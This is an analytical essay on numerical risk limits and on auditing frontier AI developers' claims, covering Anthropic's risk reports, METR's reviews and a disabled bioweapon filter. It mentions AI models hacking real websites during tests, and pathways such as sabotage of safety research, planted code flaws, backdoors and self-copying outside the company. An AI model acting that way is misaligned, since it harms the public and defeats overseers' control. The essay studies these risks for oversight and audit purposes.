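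Their main argument against such limits is that AI risk estimates are too unreliable. One reason is that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable, so neither can make a good estimate alone. Another is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have uses that no developer could foresee or fairly be held responsible for. People also disagree about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

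They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on risk, model how harm could happen, and then find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards reduced it. If a later estimate still exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. In 2025, researchers led by the French non-profit SaferAI proposed a similar procedure, in which a company uses its risk tolerance to derive pairs of measurable limits, one for the model and one for its safeguards. For example, a model that could coach a novice through virology experiments might need filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests.

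The objection about unreliable estimates covers several problems, and some are easier to fix than others.

The hardest problem to solve seems to be that attackers adapt. A valve that fails 1 time in 100 this year will probably do about the same next year, but a filter that stops 999 of 1,000 attempts may stop none once someone publishes a way around it. The nuclear industry mostly avoids this problem. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals. For attackers, it instead describes the kind of assault a plant must withstand and tests the guards with mock attacks, which is fairly similar to combining a capability threshold with adversarial testing of safeguards. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical limits for accidents better than for deliberate misuse.

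AI lacks measured failure rates for each step that leads to harm. This gap matters more than the lack of crash statistics like aviation's, because aviation's own limit is far too strict to check against crashes. Barrett and colleagues' step-by-step model of cyberattacks partly fills this gap, though experts still supplied many of its numbers.

Whether a risk estimate passes a limit can depend on how an auditor treats its uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1 in 5,000 and the estimate is 1 in 50,000, but the estimate could be 50 times too high or too low, with 95% confidence. The top of the range is then 1 in 1,000, which is over the limit. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible values is about 1 in 6,800, which only just passes. Two auditors could agree on the whole analysis and still reach opposite verdicts because one used the average and the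 other used the top of the range. A regulator can prevent this by stating which figure to compare with the limit. The NRC uses the average, which gives some weight to the possibility that the central estimate is badly wrong.

**Easily adjusted estimates.** If an attack has five steps and a company lowers its probability estimate for each by 20%, the estimated probability of the whole attack succeeding falls by about two-thirds, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any of them to aim for a particular total. This would help only if the assessors didn't all share the company's optimism. Verbal ratings are even easier for a company to adjust, though, and an outsider is less likely to notice.

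### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic publishes verbal risk ratings in its periodic *Risk Report* (2026). The February edition rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from AI sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The "very low" rating for automated research lacks the words "but not negligible", which might imply that this risk was negligible, but nothing in the ratings confirms it.

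The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much more detailed argument about misalignment, mainly concerning two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects misaligned behaviour to cause despite safeguards. It considers eight pathways to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, hidden code flaws that would help a future model, and a model copying itself outside the company.

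Anthropic then divides the risk along these pathways according to the kind of misalignment that would cause it. "Known" misalignment is a kind the company has reason to think exists. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across many situations, so tests should reveal it, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears in so few that tests could miss it. For each kind, the expected harm is:

chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

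This resembles the formula for expected harm from attacks, with words in place of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm (one rating for chance and harm together) | | Likely |

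This lets an auditor disagree with one entry without rejecting the whole argument. But the likelihoods are given in words, so nobody can multiply them to get an expected death toll. Suppose pervasive misalignment would kill a million people without safeguards, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards have a 60% chance of preventing this. If a "very low" chance means 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 400 deaths. If it means 1 in a million, the expected toll is 0.4. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

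The amount of added risk is not fixed either. In February, Anthropic gave a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the sabotage risk it prioritised. That increase would add five percentage points to a likelihood of 10%, but only 1 in 20,000 to a likelihood of 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms because, for example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

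In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In its later safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the August report that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating.

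Raising the rating anyway was reasonable, because much of the argument depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. The argument's first claim is that models probably can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence, and several later claims rest on the lack of such evidence as a sign of safety. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during tests, and that the company found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

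As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic initially puts the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 1 in 100 and then finds no sign of it. If its monitoring would catch such misalignment 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. If the monitoring would catch it only half the time, the same lack of evidence lowers the chance to only about 1 in 200, which is ten times higher.

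Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants in a model, as "low". As thezvi notes, the total risk must then be at least "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If so, Anthropic could not have rated the total "very low" in August, whatever the incidents revealed. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but thezvi reports that the August version excludes them. The rating therefore rose even though the definition got narrower, and an auditor could not safely treat the February and August ratings as measurements of the same thing.

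Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractors' exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also retrospectively raised the February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a reader can't tell whether the change means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

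Anthropic could easily fix part of this by publishing a probability range for each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this in its reports, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. AI companies would need a finer scale, because even HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is one-fiftieth of the IPCC's lowest cut-off. The ranges would be rough, but outsiders could then argue that a risk belonged in a different one.

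OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is no more precise. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "acceptable levels" of risk or say how large the "appropriate safety margins" it promises will be. It does treat the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. That is a sensible precaution, but it concerns capabilities, so an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths was acceptable.

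### Absolute and marginal risk

A company that did publish a limit would also have to decide whose risk to count. Anthropic assesses marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. It also assesses absolute risk, by which it means the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Measuring absolute risk and measuring marginal risk can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and together the models create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50 people. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, all five companies would pass if the limit applied to marginal risk and fail if it applied to absolute risk.

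A good argument for using marginal risk is that if withdrawing a model would save nobody, its users would lose the benefits for nothing. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. But they warn that if companies also consider the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

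Small increases can also accumulate. If each new model adds a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year to what is already on the market, each is well below a marginal limit of 1 in 5,000. After 20 releases, the added risk is 1 in 2,500, twice the limit, though no company has broken the rule. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, prevents this.

An auditor would probably find absolute risk easier to assess, because assessing marginal risk requires the same work plus a judgement about what competitors' models can do and whether attackers would switch to them. Absolute risk also seems the better standard for a regulator, which can restrict all five companies at once. A single company can't do that, so it can reasonably consider marginal risk as well, as long as it publishes both figures. Otherwise, it could call its risk low when it meant only that its competitors were just as dangerous.

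Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits. In February, it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing to develop AI kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Maritime regulators have tried to make a similar comparison numerically. They used airlines' safety record and revenue to estimate how much benefit should accompany each expected death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues caution that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out some of them, such as scientific discoveries. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Another problem with Anthropic's test is that the company counts its own continued success as a benefit, and a competitor with worse safeguards could make the same argument.

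## Auditing a claim that mass harm is unlikely

When a developer rates its catastrophic risk as "low", an auditor can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens. The auditor has to examine the work behind the rating, which means asking three questions:

1. Did the developer follow its own procedure?
2. Is its evidence accurate?
3. Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test each new model on 300 virology questions and to add safeguards if the score reaches 31%. The company reports a score of 28%, releases the model, and concludes that the model adds very little risk of a mass-casualty attack.

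To check the procedure, an auditor needs a dated copy of the framework, the test logs and the record of who approved the release. An experienced compliance auditor could do most of this with some technical help, and two such auditors should agree. Checking the evidence requires more access, because the auditor has to rerun the test on the released version of the model, preferably without its safeguards, and read the individual answers. This work needs machine-learning engineers and someone who can mark virology questions.

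People who understand weapons, epidemics and terrorism would have to judge whether a score of 28% means very little risk. They would need the company's threat models and trial data, as well as intelligence the company doesn't have about who is trying to make such weapons.

A good answer to one audit question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A company can follow a bad procedure perfectly, draw the wrong conclusion from correctly reported scores, or reach a correct conclusion from inadequate evidence.

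### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence different kinds of audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

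AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on company statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

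They want auditors to have access to the insides of models, training processes, records of governance, interviews with staff and information about how computing power is allocated. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a change to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days.

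Nobody can yet rule out serious deception, so every finding depends on the company's records being genuine. That is a modest assumption when an auditor has test logs, emails and minutes that all agree, because forging them consistently would take many people's help, but a much bigger one when the auditor has only the company's own summary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the best public record of outsiders trying to audit such claims. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was low.

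In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February version and one of a revised draft, and explained how the reviews differed. Publishing both is good practice because companies often fix mistakes after a reviewer points them out. If the reviewer published only its last review, readers couldn't tell whether the company's original reasoning was sound. The reviewer would also be judging changes it had suggested, which accountants call a self-review threat.

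In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

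The missing answer made the evidence inaccurate, but the small sample probably weakened the argument more. Suppose 20 researchers answer a survey and none thinks a model could replace a colleague. We can then be 95% confident only that no more than 14% of all the company's researchers think so. If one of the 20 never answered, that limit rises to 15%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. An auditor who had to choose between "pass" and "fail" could have defended either.

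Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Without that assessment, readers can't tell whether a thin public argument has a stronger private one behind it.

The October review of the August report's misalignment section involved much less access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. With only the report, the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported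 its conclusion but could do little to check whether the evidence was accurate.

METR received far more information for its November reviews. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power and efficiency of training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

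In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This was METR's most awkward finding for Anthropic's August report, and METR reached it when it had the most access. The October review covered another subject, so this one comparison can't prove that greater access led to the finding.

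### Why a factor of 2 was hard to audit

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. The threshold doesn't include deaths. It is a proxy for the danger that AI will improve faster than people can check it, and it seems like a good one for an auditor because it contains a number.

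In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

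METR made its own estimate of the factor for October 2025. It divided the rate at which Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks after that month by the rate before it. Its main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

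Even with a firm estimate, two auditors could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because several parts of the threshold's definition are open to interpretation.

One question is how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that 80% share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it.

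The factor also depends on the baseline. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. Progress since then has been 19 points a year, so a baseline of 10 points a year gives a factor of 1.9 and a baseline of 9 gives 2.1. However, researchers were already using AI during the baseline period, so comparing today's pace with a time before AI helped at all might give a higher factor.

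Auditors would also have to decide what counts as progress. The benchmarks measure performance on well-specified tasks that a computer or a person can grade. Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

| What the auditor measures | Factor | Has it reached 2? |
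|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Only just short |
| Benchmark progress in October, main estimate | 1.9 | No |
| The same progress, counting only AI's share | 1.7 | No |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team in October | About 2 | Borderline |
| Benchmark progress in October, top of the interval | 2.8 | Yes |

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, so a factor of 2 in October wouldn't prove that the report was wrong.

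Anthropic's private report and METR's review both say it is plausible that the factor had reached 2. They differ mainly on how to describe that to the public, and on how sure a company should be before it treats a threshold as crossed. For an early warning, "plausible" seems enough, because a false alarm would mean some extra security work for Anthropic, while missing a real crossing could leave a powerful model badly protected. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, acting before it was certain that the model was Critical.

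One reasonable objection is that if any plausible crossing counts, a company with very uncertain estimates might have to act at a central estimate of 1.4, and the stated threshold of 2 would mean little. Anthropic could solve this by stating the probability at which it would act, such as a 20% chance that the factor exceeds 2. Treating METR's interval for October as a probability distribution puts that chance at roughly 40%.

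METR's team also provides a small test of whether auditors with the same evidence would agree. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at METR, read the team's report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

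Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

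Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His argument is a fair reason to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

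### A fact that an audit can settle

The August report also disclosed a failure that was much easier to verify. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms and had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* attributes the gap to a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the filters' blocking and also stopped them from logging alerts, so they could not warn anyone. Many of the outside firms that recruited the contractors also lacked checks that could stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

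Two auditors with the configuration files and raw transcripts should agree on whether the filters ran. They wouldn't need to estimate a base rate, choose a causal test or decide what "catastrophic" means.

Anthropic found the gap itself in April 2026, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Its February risk report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer who read only that report would have seen nothing about them to question. An auditor with access to the systems could have found the problem in an afternoon by listing every route to the models and testing each with a harmless request that the filter was supposed to block.

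It is less certain whether the gap did any harm. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the transcripts for dangerous biology, and it flagged 1,197 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly worrying misuse.

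This is somewhat reassuring, but if Sonnet 5 missed half the dangerous exchanges, there could be as many unread ones as it flagged. An auditor could measure the miss rate by hiding 200 known dangerous exchanges among the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

Anthropic also disclosed a separate incident in which contractors at a data-labelling firm used a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, which was not public. Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider and shut it off within 90 minutes.

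Accounts differ on how the filter gap affected Anthropic's risk ratings. Clubic reports that the rating for chemical and biological weapons rose from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The Russian article instead connects the gap to the misalignment rating. This is probably a mistake, since Anthropic attributed the change in that rating to cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic was right to raise the biological rating even though it found no misuse. An important safeguard had been off for eleven months without anyone noticing, and the company sensibly reasoned that this made other undiscovered problems more likely. But an auditor can't determine from the transcripts how far to raise the rating. One auditor might keep it at "very low" because nothing bad seems to have happened, and another might raise it to "medium" because Anthropic's other safeguards could have similar gaps.

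Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons between the two reports. According to the Russian article, the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only those that can replace scarce human experts. An auditor checking Anthropic's procedure would need to know which version applied on each date.

### Who may audit, and who pays

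METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR also says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens for its research, and a company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate next time. There is no sign that this has softened METR's findings, and its May review was quite blunt. Still, donations are unlikely to pay for annual audits of every large developer.

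The usual alternative is for the company to hire its own auditor, which gives it an incentive to choose a lenient one. Economists including Esther Duflo tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay for audits of their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

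The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. An AI regulator could similarly recheck test scores and filters, but not a claim that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is "very low". Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would help in either case.

Brundage and colleagues propose other protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal.

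Control over publication may matter as much as money. Companies have good reason to correct errors and remove dangerous details, but a veto also lets them suppress the verdict. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the three that go against it. The public would see seven favourable reviews and might conclude that outsiders always agree with the company. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but one published review doesn't show that no company has ever blocked a different one. The November terms were better because METR could disclose that it had been asked to redact evidence.

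Anthropic has announced a separate plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, and METR expects future work to have different terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review the misalignment section, which assessed Mythos 5 among other models. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was an honest account of Anthropic's beliefs, but that one passage was more reassuring than the full record justified and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic published the criticism and accepted it as fair. This seems a quick way to find mistakes, but it can't replace an independent audit, because Anthropic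 trains the model, chooses what it can read and decides whether to publish the result.

Lawmakers can take some of these choices away from companies. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed auditors. Licensing would exclude unqualified auditors, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed firm. Under the bill, auditors would also have to answer the hardest of the three questions, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, before anyone has agreed on how to answer it. Auditors in Illinois will have a narrower task, mainly comparing a company's conduct with its own framework.

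The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and access to their models, including source code. It can evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have a right to be heard but can't veto the findings.

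These powers solve the problem of access better than a voluntary agreement does. They don't increase the number of experts, though, and METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The act also applies mainly to models that companies make available in the EU, so the Commission's powers may be weaker over unreleased models like those METR's November assessment relied on.

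### A checklist for a 50-casualty threshold

Anterola and colleagues point out that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. A common checklist would at least show which parts of a claim an auditor had checked.

Suppose a developer claims that its model, with safeguards, has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of materially contributing to a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The casualty figure comes from SB 53 and the likelihood from the British limit for industrial accidents. The auditor has AAL-2 access, and the findings below are invented.

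| What the auditor checks | What the auditor finds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The developer set its limit, baseline and counting rules before testing | The document predates the first test by three weeks | Verifiable |
| It ran every promised test on the released model | It ran all nine, but used an earlier version for one | Verifiable |
| The people who approved the release saw the unfavourable results | Minutes and interviews confirm this | Verifiable |
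| The reported test scores are correct | Two reruns give 27% and 29%; the developer reported 28% | Verifiable |
| Filters run on every route to the model | They run on 13 of 14 routes | Verifiable |
| Filters stop 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests | They stop 970 out of 1,000 | Verifiable |
| Filters will stop what attackers try next year | Testers found two new ways through in a month | Judgement |
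| The tests measure what really stops attackers | Two biologists disagree about the importance of laboratory skill | Judgement |
| Help with a harmless laboratory task predicts help with an attack | The task resembles some steps of an attack but not others | Judgement |
| The developer applied "material contribution" correctly | It ignored help that only saves time; a court might not | Judgement |
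| The public summary matches the internal report | The summary omits the uncertainty in the main estimate | Judgement |
| The number of groups that will attempt an attack each year | The developer assumes 5; outside experts suggest 1 to 50 | Unverifiable at present |
| The chance that a real attempt succeeds and harms more than 50 people | No one has enough data on real attempts | Unverifiable at present |
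| The total risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year | The developer estimates 1 in 20,000; plausible inputs give 1 in 500 to 1 in a million | Unverifiable at present |

The auditor should give a separate verdict on each of the three questions. The developer followed its procedure except for one test. Its evidence is mostly accurate, but one route has no filter, and the filters are less effective than the developer claimed. The auditor should issue a disclaimer of opinion on whether the risk is below 1 in 5,000. Accountants use this term for a formal statement that there isn't enough evidence to reach a verdict. The developer can fix the unfiltered route and run the missing test within days. A verdict on the total risk would require intelligence agencies to share what they know about failed plots, and experts to agree on how to turn that information into a probability.
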